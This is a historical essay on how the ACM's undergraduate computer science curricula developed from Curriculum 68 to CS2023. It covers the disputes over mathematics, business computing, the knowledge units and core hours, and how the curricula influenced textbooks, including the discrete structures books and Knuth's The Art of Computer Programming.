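Reviewing the plan for the trade magazine *Datamation* in May 1968, an anonymous writer admired it and thought it far better than the jumble of courses in many college catalogues, but complained that the committee had taken computer science to mean scientific computing. Everyday commercial tasks such as file management, sorting and producing reports were hidden in advanced courses, which students could take only after studying algorithms, numerical analysis and the theory of syntax. "Freezing out the business administration student seems somewhat arbitrary," the reviewer wrote (quoted in Hemmendinger). The reviewer doubted that any business-minded student would put up with the curriculum, and expected it to determine what many colleges taught for years.

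Part of this criticism was unfair, because the compulsory data structures course covered sorting and did not depend on numerical analysis. The reviewer, though sympathetic, also counted five of the twelve core courses as mathematics. The twelve were apparently the eight compulsory computing courses and the four compulsory mathematics courses. If so, the fifth was probably discrete structures or numerical calculus, both of which the committee had classified as computer science.

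In a dissertation on data processing education, Schrage reported a related complaint from business and industry that computer education had little to do with the tasks people performed at work. The complaint was about computer education in general, but he also described Curriculum 68 as one of two classic documents that curricula referred to. Two-year colleges came closer to teaching what employers wanted. Their data processing core included accounting, systems analysis, communication skills and at least one programming course, usually in COBOL, the main language for business programs.

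Richard Hamming, a consultant to the committee, won the ACM's Turing Award in 1968. In his award lecture, *One Man's View of Computer Science*, Hamming (1969) called the committee's report excellent but wanted a more practical degree. He distinguished science, which is concerned with what is possible, from engineering, which involves choosing a method that meets practical and economic aims. He thought "computer engineering" would be a more accurate name for the field, although he would not have changed the name. Several friends who hired programmers had told him they did not want computer science graduates, who they said wrote fancy programs that did not really work and failed to finish jobs on time.

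Hamming proposed that every student take a laboratory course and design, build, debug and document a program of reasonable size, such as a simplified compiler. Teachers would judge the program's style, efficiency, documentation and freedom from errors, and fail anyone whose work was too poor in any of these. He also wanted students to take a strong minor in a subject other than computer science or mathematics. He thought graduates with no experience of using computers to get useful results would know everything about the tool except how to use it. He found many of the proposed courses padded, and wanted teachers to cover a few typical methods instead of every detail.

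Hamming did not support the business students, however. He thought the importance of business applications and the wide use of COBOL did not settle whether computer scientists should teach them. He asked whether a business department could teach the material far better, and whether it was fundamental to other parts of computer science. Because resources were limited, he wanted other departments to teach most applications.

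He had also changed his mind about how much mathematics to require. He used to argue that heavy requirements would exclude many of the best people, since many highly rated programmers knew little formal mathematics. By 1968 he expected graduates to need mathematics for problems such as sharing a computer's resources among several programs, and he believed that few people could learn much new mathematics in their thirties or later. He decided it was better to require too much than too little, though he said he was not happy that this would keep out many people of the kind who had contributed in the past.

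Hamming objected to the habits of pure mathematicians, who in his view taught many of the courses and took no responsibility for whether an answer was useful. This was also boundary work, in which Hamming stressed usefulness as Tyndall had when arguing against religion. He said openly that he did so because computer science would need a great deal of money, and society usually paid more willingly when it could see practical returns.

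Hamming also differed from the committee on social questions. He wanted the computer science curriculum to cover ethics, professional behaviour and social responsibility. He complained, for instance, that most programmers thought they could take any program with them when they changed employers. He doubted that a separate course would help and wanted every professor to teach these things by example.

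In his 1982 survey of the development of computer science, Seymour Pollack wrote that Curriculum 68's mathematical orientation "sharpened its contrast with more pragmatic alternatives" (quoted in Hemmendinger). By then the ACM had published several of those alternatives itself. Pollack also recorded criticism that the committee had neglected applications and professional preparation for fields such as commercial data processing.

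### The data processing option and the information systems curricula

For students interested in business, the committee suggested a specialization in data processing, one of four it proposed. The electives were simulation, information retrieval and course A8, with further courses from areas such as statistics and operations research. But the specialization included no accounting, economics or management. Its two optional intermediate courses, compiler construction and switching theory, were also the two the committee suggested for future systems programmers. None of the sample timetables had room for simulation or A8.

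The committee's request for a "true-to-life" programming project partly answers Hamming's complaint about practical work. But Hamming thought the committee's suggestions for arranging one, such as summer jobs, would rarely work, so he wanted a demanding course under the department's control. Both thought students needed real projects, but they disagreed about how far a department should be responsible for providing them.

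The larger response came from a second ACM committee, on computer education for management, which was starting its work when Curriculum 68 appeared. Its chairman, Daniel Teichroew, had been a consultant to the Curriculum 68 committee. Robert Ashenhurst of the University of Chicago, whom the Curriculum 68 committee thanked for special assistance, edited the second committee's report, a plan for master's degrees in information systems that the ACM published in 1972. Information systems are the combinations of people, procedures and computers that supply an organization with information. An undergraduate plan followed in 1973.

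Unlike the first committee, the second had members from companies, with two of the ten working for Weyerhaeuser and Xerox. Its thirteen courses covered the analysis of organizations as well as computing. The committee distinguished information analysis, finding out what information people need, from system design, which turns those needs into a plan for hardware and software. If a warehouse keeps running out of stock, an information analyst asks what the staff need to know and whether better information would help, since the committee thought organizations could sometimes solve such problems best without a computer. A system designer works out which files and programs the warehouse needs. One person often did both jobs, and the committee wanted students to understand both.

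Others were trying to define business computing at the same time. In 1969 an official of the Data Processing Management Association, a society that focused on working programmers, outlined a five-year degree for business systems analysts. Students would begin with computing, accounting, economics and management, and would work at jobs in alternate quarters of the last three years. The required courses included operations research but no calculus. In West Germany, an economic institute at the University of Cologne published a memorandum, *Corporate Information Systems Engineering and Business and Information Systems Engineering* (1969), which called business computing a necessary extension of general computer science. That wording tied the two subjects more closely than the ACM did.

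The new ACM curricula gave business students programs of their own but kept the 1968 boundary around computer science. The second committee acknowledged the first report as its model and called its own area "different but related". It also excluded programming jobs from its recommendations, as the first committee had excluded many of them. In 1981 the ACM described the information systems curricula as "quite different from computer science curricula" in a collection that also contained a plan for two-year degrees in computer programming. That year it published another plan, for the vocational training of operators. The ACM now had curricula for the people its first committee had excluded, to be taught in the kinds of institution that committee had recommended.

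The separation was incomplete, because the 1972 plan included options for master's degrees in computer science, which let a department teach some of the material without setting up a new degree. But the division into separate degrees lasted. According to Hemmendinger, a 2005 overview of computing curricula treated computer science and information systems as two of five disciplines and proposed no core for all five. The separate curricula therefore did more to make the exclusion permanent than to end it, although they reduced the hardship for students who wanted to work in business computing.

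### What departments gained, and who was left out

A clear boundary helped departments get money and posts. Hamming cited George Forsythe's observation that officials in Washington tended to see computer science as part of applied mathematics and so asked mathematicians for advice about grants. The ACM's committee recommended a separate academic unit that would appoint and promote its own staff and control its own budget, space and equipment. Such a unit was easier to justify for a subject with its own core than for a collection of courses that other departments could teach.

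The committee kept the subject narrow for students who specialized in it, but it also wanted the people who ran computer science programmes to teach the basic courses for students in other fields. A presidential advisory panel had estimated that about 75% of undergraduates were in programmes where some training in computing would be useful. The committee argued that having computer science programmes teach these students would make better use of teachers and keep the material up to date. Other departments could still teach special applications of their own.

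The boundary probably helped the ACM as well. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), a reviewer of Nathan Ensmenger's *The Computer Boys Take Over* described how the ACM competed with the Data Processing Management Association (DPMA) to define the programming profession. The DPMA offered a certificate exam in data processing, but interest declined after a few years, partly because it was unclear whether the certificate met industry's needs. The ACM was narrower but came to play a larger part in defining the field through its standard degrees. Programmers' professional status remained unsettled, and many people who worked in computing thought the curriculum was too theoretical.

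The ACM acknowledged in 1981 that many small colleges could not afford a programme like Curriculum 68, and it had written a smaller one for them. The evidence that the curriculum excluded individual students is weaker. *Datamation*'s reviewer predicted that business students would stay away, and Hamming expected the mathematics to exclude capable people, but neither had figures to support this.

The reviewer in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine pointed out that computer science departments grew largely out of mathematics and electrical engineering, which were both heavily male in the 1960s, and inherited their shortage of women. The reviewer added this point to Ensmenger's account, which is mainly about programmers in industry. The same imbalance appears in the ACM's list of contributors, where only one of the seventy-six committee members, consultants and other helpers, Mary D'Imperio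 of the Department of Defense, has a recognizably female first name. The list cannot show how many women the degree requirements later kept out. Some employers added to the imbalance by using personality tests to choose programmers. These tests favoured antisocial traits, which the employers regarded as typically male.

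## How and why was the core rewritten after 1968?

The ACM replaced the core of Curriculum 68 after eleven years and has revised it about once a decade since. Each committee had to fit a growing subject into a degree of fixed length. Computer scientists also disagreed about how much of that degree should be programming and how much mathematics. Curriculum 78 removed discrete structures from the computer science core, and they did not return until 2001.

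### Curriculum 78

The ACM's curriculum committee met in 1974 to consider a revision. Hemmendinger quotes an account of the meeting by Gerald Engel, later one of the five editors of Curriculum 78. The participants agreed that basic computer science was the study of programming languages for implementing data structures on hardware, and that this "heart" of the subject required no mathematics beyond high school. Engel's summary did not mention algorithms, which the first course of the 1968 curriculum had emphasized. Curriculum 78, published in March 1979, restored them but kept programming at the centre.

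The new core had eight courses:

- CS1 and CS2, Computer Programming I and II
- CS3, Introduction to Computer Systems, which taught assembly language
- CS4, Introduction to Computer Organization
- CS5, Introduction to File Processing
- CS6, Operating Systems and Computer Architecture I
- CS7, Data Structures and Algorithm Analysis
- CS8, Organization of Programming Languages

Students took CS1 and then CS2, after which they could take CS3, CS4, CS5 or CS8. CS6 required CS3 and CS4, and CS7 required CS5. The editors suggested spending 45% of CS1 on a programming language and another 45% on developing algorithms. The largest share of CS2, 40%, went to structured programming, in which programmers build a program from a few standard patterns of sequence, choice and repetition and work out the details step by step. The editors wanted teachers to stress good programming style in every course.

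Several changes matched complaints about the 1968 degree. Richard Hamming, who had wanted a more practical degree, contributed to Curriculum 78. Its first objective was for graduates to be able to write correct, readable and well-documented programs in a reasonable time. File management, which *Datamation*'s reviewer had found lacking in the 1968 curriculum, became compulsory in CS5. The editors pointed out that much of the job market was in business computing. They also wanted computer science staff to teach a course on computers and society, which the 1968 committee had hoped other departments would help to develop. The course was an elective, but departments were to require it if they did not cover the material elsewhere.

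Two computing courses that were compulsory in 1968 were no longer in the core. Two electives in numerical mathematics replaced numerical calculus. Discrete structures became a more advanced mathematics course, MA 4, which built on calculus and linear algebra. Students still had to take MA 4, but it was a prerequisite for only one computing course, an elective on automata and computability. No core course had a college mathematics prerequisite. The core still included some material from discrete structures. For example, CS4 covered truth tables and Boolean functions, and 15% of the time in CS7 was for graphs.

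The editors called mathematics "vitally important" to computer scientists but moved it out partly for practical reasons. They would have liked mathematics departments to help develop discrete mathematics courses for computing students, but recognized that this would add heavily to those departments' teaching. Until such courses became common, they thought computer science would have to rely on what most mathematics departments already offered.

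A student now needed at least 36 semester hours of computer science, six more than in 1968, and 15 of mathematics, three fewer. The editors described their elementary courses as "merely" a sample. They insisted on the topics, listing 27 at the elementary level, but let departments arrange them differently. People remembered the courses rather than the topics, and many universities still call their first programming course CS1.

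### Two objections to Curriculum 78

Anthony Ralston had contributed to Curriculum 78, but in February 1980 he and Mary Shaw criticized it in *Communications of the ACM*. In the title, they asked whether computer science was "really that unmathematical". According to Hemmendinger, they objected that the mathematics was so loosely connected to the computing courses, and they proposed a two-year sequence in discrete mathematics to accompany the core.

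Ralston and Shaw objected more to the order of courses than to the amount of mathematics, since students still had to take five mathematics courses. The editors believed that mathematics could be integral to the degree without being a prerequisite for most of it. But a teacher of data structures can only use mathematics that the students already know. In 1968 that teacher could assume a course in sets, logic and graphs, while in 1978 the students might not take one until later. Ralston and Shaw had the better argument on this point. Whether computing students needed two years of discrete mathematics is a separate question, and no later ACM committee required that much.

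The other objection came from liberal arts colleges, most of which had small computing departments. Richard Austing and Engel, both editors of Curriculum 78, later recalled wanting a curriculum that would suit such colleges, but Dziallas and Fincher found few references to these colleges in the report. At a 1984 conference session on small colleges, many attendees were annoyed that the basic theme was how far the colleges would have to water down the curriculum. With money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a group of liberal arts teachers met in 1984 and 1985 and published their own model in 1986.

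The group, now called the Liberal Arts Computer Science Consortium, thought Curriculum 78 was obsolete because it left the principles of the subject to advanced electives. The group's core had six courses: two introductory courses, then computer organization, algorithms, theory of computation, and programming languages. Students also took three computing electives, an early course in discrete mathematics, and two more mathematics courses. The group also worked out how a department of three could divide the teaching. It believed a small core could be more scientific than a large one because it kept the theory and left out applications.

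### "Computing as a Discipline" and the knowledge units of 1991

In 1985 the ACM, in cooperation with the IEEE Computer Society, set up a task force to write a new description of the core of the subject. Its chairman, Peter Denning, told Dziallas and Fincher that he wanted computing to "find its own voice" and that describing it as a field of programmers was "just a giant mistake". The task force reported in 1988 and published a condensed version, "Computing as a Discipline", in January 1989.

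"Computing as a Discipline" defined computing as "the systematic study of algorithmic processes that describe and transform information", including their theory, analysis, design, efficiency, implementation and application. It identified the fundamental question as what can be efficiently automated. The definition made algorithms central again and covered computer engineering as well as computer science.

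The task force thought every area of computing involved three ways of working, which it called paradigms: theory, abstraction (by which it meant modelling) and design. For the problem of finding the shortest route through a road network, for example, a theorist might prove how many steps a method needs in the worst case. Someone working by abstraction might build a model of traffic and test its predictions, and a designer would build a system that drivers can use. Denning traced the three paradigms to mathematics, science and engineering, and argued that computing blended them in a new way.

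The task force divided the subject into nine areas. Five dealt with programs and the machines that run them: algorithms and data structures, programming languages, computer architecture, operating systems, and software engineering. The other four were numerical and symbolic computing, databases and information retrieval, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human-computer interaction.

Denning's report described the field, and a second committee turned that description into a degree curriculum, *Computing Curricula 1991*. It was the first curriculum that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published jointly. The committee's co-chairman, Allen Tucker, had worked on both Denning's report and the 1986 liberal arts model. The committee kept the report's nine areas and added two: an introduction to a programming language, and social, ethical and professional issues. It also listed twelve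 ideas, such as efficiency and security, that were to recur throughout the degree.

The largest change was that the committee prescribed 56 knowledge units instead of courses. Each unit was a small block of topics with a minimum number of lecture hours, and the total was 283 hours. One of the units, the introduction to a programming language, was optional. The idea of small units came from a curriculum that the IEEE Computer Society had published on its own in 1983. A department could put a unit on sorting into a programming course, an algorithms course or a course on files, as long as students covered it somewhere. Someone who worked on the 1991 report told Dziallas and Fincher that the committee wanted one model for small colleges, universities and engineering schools.

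The committee also encouraged "breadth-first" introductions, which show students the range of the subject before they specialize in programming. Few departments adopted them. Hemmendinger says this was because there were few textbooks and because a broad first course required changes to most of the courses that followed it.

Discrete mathematics stayed outside the 283 hours, in a separate half-year of mathematics that also included calculus. The liberal arts group still found the core too heavy. In 1996 it published a revised model that reduced the core to 240 hours, mostly by cutting architecture, operating systems and software methodology, but gave algorithms more time.

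### The return of discrete structures in 2001

The CC2001 Task Force's draft of the next report, *Computing Curricula 2001* (2000), acknowledged that departments had sometimes found the 1991 recommendations harder to adopt than Curriculum 78. Departments had to design their own courses from the knowledge units, and many would have preferred ready-made ones. The most common complaint was that the core was too large. The task force kept the units but added detailed courses and six ways to begin a degree, three of them named after styles of programming. It covered only computer science and left computer engineering, software engineering, information systems and information technology to separate volumes.

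The 2001 core had 280 hours in fourteen areas, including 43 hours of discrete structures. An earlier draft of that area, *Discrete Structures*, had 37 hours: twelve on methods of proof, ten on logic, six on sets, functions and relations, five on counting, and four on graphs and trees. The draft put much more weight on proof than the 1968 discrete structures course had, and it dropped semigroups and groups. Students were to learn, for example, how to prove a statement about every whole number by induction, a method that can also show that a program that calls itself gives the right answer.

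The new core included discrete mathematics, as Ralston and Shaw had argued it should, but the 43 hours it received amount to only about one course. Critics also complained that the new committee had left out computing topics, particularly in programming languages, that would have used the mathematics.

### Two tiers, then a choice of depth

An interim revision in 2008 raised the core to 290 hours. By then the committees had to find room for subjects such as computer security and parallel computing, in which a program runs on several processors at once, and they could not keep adding hours indefinitely.

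In response, the ACM and IEEE Computer Society's *Computer Science Curricula 2013* (2013) split the core into two tiers. Every degree was to include all 165 hours of Tier 1 and at least 80% of the 143 hours of Tier 2, ideally 90% or more. The whole core came to 308 hours, but a department that took the minimum needed about 279, slightly fewer than in 2001.

The committee pointed out that many strong degrees lacked at least an hour of the previous core, and that it was misleading to imply that they were not computer science degrees. One member told Dziallas and Fincher in an interview that it was "bogus" to exclude a strong programme because it covered only 273 of 280 hours. Another participant thought that even Tier 1 was too big, since some good programmes did not cover all of it.

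The latest revision is *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), usually known as CS2023. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) joined the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society as an author for the first time. The task force reduced the knowledge areas (KAs) from eighteen to seventeen and divided the important topics differently. "CS Core" topics, which total 270 hours, are for every student. "KA Core" topics are for programmes that choose to go further into an area.

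The task force drew this as a sunflower, with a centre that is the same for every department and petals that each department chooses whether to fill in. A department specializing in systems might take most of the KA Core in operating systems and networking and almost none in graphics. Under the 2013 rules, it would still have had to cover nearly all of Tier 2.

Some areas lost many of their required hours. Software engineering fell from 28 hours over both tiers to six, with another 21 available as KA Core. Mathematics grew from 41 hours to 55, and the task force renamed the area Mathematical and Statistical Foundations. *Mathematical and Statistical Foundations (MSF)*, a late ACM draft, divided the 55 hours into 29 of discrete mathematics, 11 of probability, 10 of statistics and 5 of linear algebra. According to the draft, fields such as machine learning and quantum computing also depend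 on continuous mathematics. In a survey of nearly 600 computer science teachers, 98% rated probability and statistics as important, and 89% rated linear algebra as important.

They nevertheless kept the compulsory mathematics small. They admitted that many students were unenthusiastic about the subject, and some colleges limited how many courses a major could require. The 15 hours of statistics and linear algebra were meant to cover basic definitions, so that every graduate would at least recognize terms such as "standard deviation" and "vector". They set no compulsory hours for calculus, although the survey found that most programmes already required a first course in it.

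| Report | Unit of prescription | Size of the core | Place of discrete structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum 68 | Courses | 10 courses: 8 fixed and 2 chosen from a list | Compulsory computer science course |
| Curriculum 78 | Topics, arranged in sample courses | 8 courses | Required mathematics course, outside the core |
| 1991 | Knowledge units | 283 hours | Required mathematics, outside the core |
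| 2001 | Knowledge units, with suggested courses | 280 hours | In the core, 43 hours |
| 2008 (interim) | Knowledge units | 290 hours | In the core, 43 hours |
| 2013 | Topics in two tiers | 308 hours, of which about 279 were the minimum | In the core, 41 hours |
| CS2023 | Topics, as CS Core or KA Core | 270 hours of CS Core | In the core, 29 of the 55 hours of mathematics |

The figures in this table are not directly comparable because the first two reports counted courses and the later ones count hours of classroom teaching. CS2023 assumes about 40 such hours per course. At that rate, the eight courses of 1978 would total about 320 hours, but several of them included laboratory sessions, which the later totals leave out. The 1991 total also excludes all mathematics, while the totals after it include some.

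Without mathematics, the core had 283 hours in 1991, 237 in 2001, 247 in 2008, 267 in 2013 and 215 in CS2023. These figures are approximate. Hemmendinger puts the cut between 1991 and 2001 at an eighth rather than the roughly one-sixth calculated here, perhaps because he left out the optional unit on a programming language. The 2013 figure includes Tier 2 material, some of which departments could skip. Still, students are probably required to study less computing now than in 1991, although the subject is much larger.

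### Weapon, prescription and permission

Dziallas and Fincher wanted to know what the committees had been trying to achieve, which is not always clear from the printed reports. They read the major reports, then interviewed thirteen people by video for up to an hour each, including chairs, contributors to single areas and teachers who had supplied examples. They asked each person whom else they should talk to. For Curriculum 78 they relied on existing oral histories of Austing and Engel. They analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, in which researchers draw categories from what people say instead of starting with a hypothesis.

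The study is good evidence of what committee members thought they were doing, but the sample leans towards recent reports. Five of the thirteen had worked on the 2013 report, and Sally Fincher was herself on its steering committee. The researchers also state that they studied how people produced the curricula, not how readers used them.

The purpose of ACM's curriculum reports changed as computer science became established. Once most universities taught computing, department heads had less need of a curriculum to help them argue for the subject.

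The early reports also prescribed courses, and their committees assumed they knew more about the subject than the people who would teach those courses. Some readers resented this. Someone who later worked on the 1991 report said many people thought the 1978 committee had just written down what large universities were already doing.

From 1991 the curriculum gave departments more freedom. The committee expected teachers to combine the units themselves, and departments with different degrees could all say that they followed the recommendations. According to Dziallas and Fincher, the sample courses in the 2001 report were too generic for departments to recognize their own programs in them and too numerous to serve as a standard.

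The shift from prescribing courses to letting universities choose them was uneven. The 1968 committee had already expected every university to modify its plan, and the editors of 1978 had offered their courses as samples. Later committees also reversed one another. The 2013 committee thought the invented courses of 2001 had had little effect, so it printed 84 real ones from named universities. Ten years later, Kumar and colleagues went back to invented courses because each real one depended on local conditions, such as which teachers were available. They designed packages for degrees with 8, 10, 12 or 16 computing courses.

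### How the programming languages community got its hours

The committees consulted widely, but they had to decide whose subject would lose time. The 2001 committee gave each area its own working group and invited the groups to a workshop, where each one argued for more required units. Specialists rarely suggest cutting their own area, which helps explain why the core grew from 2001 to 2013. A member of the 2013 committee said that removing old material would always upset someone.

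Programming languages had been prominent in Curriculum 78. When work began on the 2001 report, the task force had no programming languages representative and set up a working group on the subject only later. A draft then cut the area's core hours sharply. Kim Bruce, who had helped write the 1991 report, published an appeal for comments in the newsletter of SIGPLAN, the ACM's special interest group on programming languages, and SIGPLAN's executive committee wrote to the task force. The task force made some changes before publication, and the final report gave languages 21 hours, but the specialists were still dissatisfied.

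The specialists tried again during the interim revision of 2008. One participant told Dziallas and Fincher that people had sent in a hundred comments demanding a correction. The committee decided that the change was too large for an interim report, a decision the same participant called "a very close call". The specialists had now failed twice to get what they wanted through consultation, so SIGPLAN set up its own education board that year.

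For the 2013 report, SIGPLAN had two representatives on the steering committee, and its education board in effect joined the working group on languages. Together they rewrote the languages section from scratch, and the area went from 21 hours to 28. The specialists had learned that drafting was more effective than commenting on someone else's draft. A member of the 1991 committee had likewise noticed that the people willing to do a lot of the work could have a major impact.

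The gain was smaller than it looks because 20 of the 28 hours were in Tier 2, where departments could leave some material out. The committee had also moved topics between areas, so some of the increase may not have been new material. In CS2023, programming languages have 21 compulsory hours, the same as in 2001, with another 19 in the KA Core.

The liberal arts colleges had instead published a rival model curriculum after each major report. They continued until 2007, even though some of their own people, including Tucker, sat on the committees. In 2013 the committee printed three complete four-year degrees as examples, and two came from liberal arts colleges, Grinnell and Williams. One participant did not expect the liberal arts group to publish another response. Both communities did best when the report included their own material.

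### What is left of the 1968 core

Programming, data structures and programming languages have lasted best. In CS2023, software development has 43 compulsory hours, algorithms 32 and programming languages 21, which together make up more than a third of the CS Core. Curriculum 68 treated programming skill as a by-product of the degree, so programming now has a more secure place than it did in 1968.

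Discrete mathematics remains in the core in a shorter form. Students still learn about sets, relations, logic and counting, but the core lists only basic definitions for graphs and no longer includes groups or semigroups.

The study of hardware has shrunk much more. The 1968 core had a full course on computer organization and another on machine and assembly language. Architecture and organization now have nine compulsory hours between them. The last compulsory course in 1968 covered operating systems, which now have eight hours, although a separate area on the general principles of computer systems has another 18.

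Numerical calculus is no longer in the core. By 2013 the closest area was computational science, which had one core hour, on modelling and simulation. Kumar and colleagues removed that area because others already covered nearly all its computer science. The compulsory minimum no longer includes the separate calculus courses that every student took in 1968, and it keeps only five hours of linear algebra, on vectors.

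About 84 of the 270 hours belong to ten areas that had no compulsory course of their own in 1968. These areas include networking, security, databases, human-computer interaction and artificial intelligence. The largest, with 18 hours, is society, ethics and the profession.

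## How did the curricula shape textbooks?

The ACM's committees listed topics, but students mostly encountered them in textbooks. A curriculum could therefore change what a university taught if a textbook's author had read it, even if nobody in the department had.

A standard course creates a market for textbooks. A publisher has little reason to print a book for a course taught at only one university, since only students there would buy it. But universities expected to run 92 bachelor's programmes in computer science by 1968–69. If each had taught the ACM's discrete structures course to thirty students a year (a hypothetical figure), one book could have sold almost 2,800 copies each year.

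Someone who worked on the 2001 curriculum told Dziallas and Fincher that publishers can design for a market when a course has a name that is "standard and not specific to an institution". A participant who reviewed book proposals found authors explaining how their books fitted the 2001 model.

Many teachers who choose these books are not specialists in the course. One participant pointed out that universities judge staff mainly on what they publish, so preparing a sound course outside one's research takes a lot of initiative. Non-specialists have few examples of their own and are "at the mercy of the author of the textbook", who also has to consider sales. They are likely to follow the chapters and set the printed exercises, so the author settles details that the curriculum left open. Someone who worked on the 2013 report said that the choice of core "determines what people put in their textbooks,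 and what people therefore teach".

All this testimony comes from people who helped write curricula. They described how they expected the market to work but did not report sales, so the textbooks themselves are better evidence.

### What teachers used in 1968

The ACM's committee knew that teachers would be short of books, so it supplied a reading list for every course, usually with comments. The list for Introduction to Discrete Structures (B3) had sixteen entries, none of which covered the whole course. The committee thought Birkhoff and Bartee's *Modern Applied Algebra* came very close to the course in spirit, but it included little on graphs and had so far been issued only in a limited preliminary edition. The committee also admired Robert Korfhage's *Logic and Algorithms* (1966), "written in the spirit which should pervade this course", but it was a short book on logic.

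Most of the other entries dealt with one part of the course. A teacher could have combined these four, for example:

| Part of the course | Book on the committee's list | Pages | The committee's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and counting | Kemeny, Snell and Thompson, *Introduction to Finite Mathematics* (1966) | 352 | Designed mainly for students of the biological and social sciences |
| Algebraic structures | MacLane and Birkhoff, *Algebra* (1967) | 598 | Should be a main reference for this part |
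| Boolean algebra and logic | Hohn, *Applied Boolean Algebra* (1966) | 273 | Very good on the basic facts, especially their uses in electrical engineering |
| Graph theory | Busacker and Saaty, *Finite Graphs and Networks* (1965) | 294 | Good, with a very nice collection of applications |

Together, the four books come to about 1,500 pages for a one-semester course. The committee wanted teachers to illustrate every concept with examples from computer science, but it did not describe any of the books as being for computing students. Teachers would have had to find or write many of the examples themselves.

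For data structures (I1), the committee listed thirty items and warned that very little of the available material was suitable for the classroom. Most were journal articles and conference papers, and the list also included two computer manufacturers' manuals and a doctoral thesis. Only three were books by a single author. Two of those were dated 1968, and one was so new that the committee could only estimate its length.

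The shortage lasted longest in the first course, Introduction to Computing (B1), which was meant to teach problem solving through devising algorithms. In 1973 Richard Austing and Gerald Engel, who wrote the ACM's plan for small colleges, reported that no textbook taught this effectively, and they suspected that few teachers did either. They shifted the emphasis of their own first course to programming techniques, which a teacher could cover with a language manual and perhaps an existing textbook. Among their other reasons was that the new course would be easier to justify to other departments. Both men later edited Curriculum 78, which put programming at the centre of the core, so the lack of a good book on algorithms may have helped to change the curriculum.

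### The discrete structures books

Textbooks for the discrete structures course began to appear five years after Curriculum 68, and by 1975 four publishers had each included one in a computer science series. Addison-Wesley published Preparata and Yeh's *Introduction to discrete structures for computer science and engineering* (1973), and Science Research Associates published Stone's *Discrete mathematical structures and their applications* (1973). Academic Press followed with Korfhage's *Discrete Computational Structures* (1974) and McGraw-Hill with Tremblay and Manohar's *Discrete mathematical structures with applications to computer science* (1975).

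Korfhage wrote in his preface that he had designed the book for second- or third-year students, "corresponding to the course B3, Introduction to Discrete Structures", in Curriculum 68. He left out lists, circuit design and finite state machines because students would meet them in later courses, so he was also relying on the ACM's sequence of courses.

Reiliy (1974), in *B74-42 Introduction to Discrete Structures*, reviewed a textbook "inspired by course B3". Judging by the title, the textbook was almost certainly Preparata and Yeh's. The titles and dates of Stone's book and of Tremblay and Manohar's suggest a similar connection but do not prove one.

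Personal ties, as well as the market, connected the outline to the books. Korfhage had been a consultant to the Curriculum 68 committee, which defined the course, and Werner Rheinboldt, a committee member, edited the series in which Korfhage's book appeared.

Teachers first had to turn the ACM's outline into a local course and then wrote a book from what they had learned, which helps explain the delay of five years or more. Korfhage tried out drafts on several classes at Purdue and Southern Methodist University. Tremblay and Manohar taught at the University of Saskatchewan, and *An Introductory Discrete Structures Course in Computer Science* (1974) describes the course that had evolved there and the problems of preparing and teaching it. Their textbook came out the next year.

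The authors also changed the course. The ACM's outline had suggested "possibly lattices", which are sets whose members are ordered in a particular way, as one of several examples. Korfhage gave lattices a chapter, and they were one of the five main topics in the book that Reiliy reviewed. Korfhage also added a chapter on probability, and the other book had a short chapter on algorithms and Turing machines, the theoretical computers that mathematicians use to study what can be computed. The committee had asked for mathematical precision throughout, but Korfhage thought that most computer science students at this level did not appreciate the subtleties of the theory. He therefore presented the arguments informally, which made his course gentler than the one the ACM had described, and left teachers to set formal work for students who could absorb it.

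Textbooks on discrete structures continued to appear after Curriculum 78 moved the subject out of the computer science core. For *External Influences on U.S. Undergraduate Mathematics Curricula* (2013), Meyer searched a library catalogue for books with "Discrete Mathematics" or "Discrete Structures" in the title. He found 42 from 1973 to 1988 with at least one author at an American institution. If he counted only titles containing those exact phrases, he missed Stone's and Korfhage's books, so the true number is probably higher.

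Until 1984 at most two of the authors worked mainly in mathematics, and nearly all the others were in computing. From 1984 mathematicians began to predominate. Meyer gives much of the credit for this change to Anthony Ralston, the critic of Curriculum 78, who around 1980 urged mathematics departments to teach the subject. In 1970 only about 1,000 students were enrolled in such courses across all the mathematical sciences, including computer science. By autumn 2000 mathematics departments alone had about 31,000 enrolments.

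Richard Johnsonbaugh's textbook, first published in 1984, belongs to this later period. Its introduction, *About This Book*, credits the original edition with significantly influencing discrete mathematics courses and says that mathematical and engineering bodies endorsed such courses afterwards. This is Johnsonbaugh's assessment of his own book and may overstate its influence, since the ACM had already made the course compulsory in 1968. The claim is more plausible for mathematics departments, many of which were only starting to teach the subject.

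### Knuth and the science of algorithms

The historian Nathan Ensmenger argues, according to a review of his book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, that Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* did much more than fill a gap in a curriculum and established computer science as the science of algorithms. Ensmenger draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of "normal science", a period in which researchers accept a shared body of work and solve problems within it. Kuhn thought that students learned this work mainly from textbooks. Knuth made algorithms central, traced their mathematical history and helped to set the field's agenda. The reviewer, a computer scientist, at first thought it obvious that the subject was about algorithms, but conceded that people had had to make it so.

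The curriculum cannot have prompted Knuth's book. He began it for Addison-Wesley in 1962, before there was a standard course and in the year the ACM formed its subcommittee on computer science. The first volume came out in 1968. In an interview on the Cisco Press website, Knuth recalled that there was no reliable guide to the literature in 1962 and that there was a "huge need" for such a book.

Knuth advised the ACM committee, which put the first volume of his *The Art of Computer Programming* on the data structures reading list and called its second chapter the first comprehensive classification of data structures. The ACM did not get the idea of putting algorithms first from the book, since "an introduction to algorithmic processes" had already been a compulsory course in the 1965 recommendations.

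Knuth wanted to define a subject, and in *Preface to The Art of Computer Programming, Volume I* he proposed the name "analysis of algorithms" for the material in his books. He later wrote in *Algorithms in Modern Mathematics and Computer Science* that he had long been convinced that computer science was primarily the study of algorithms.

But Knuth's books did not fit the courses that universities offered. In the preface printed in the third edition (1997), he suggested using the first volume as a text for data structures, discrete mathematics or machine-language programming. Curriculum 68 had divided that material among three courses. He also warned that each chapter held more than enough material for a semester. He planned a shorter version for undergraduates but had not produced it by 1997.

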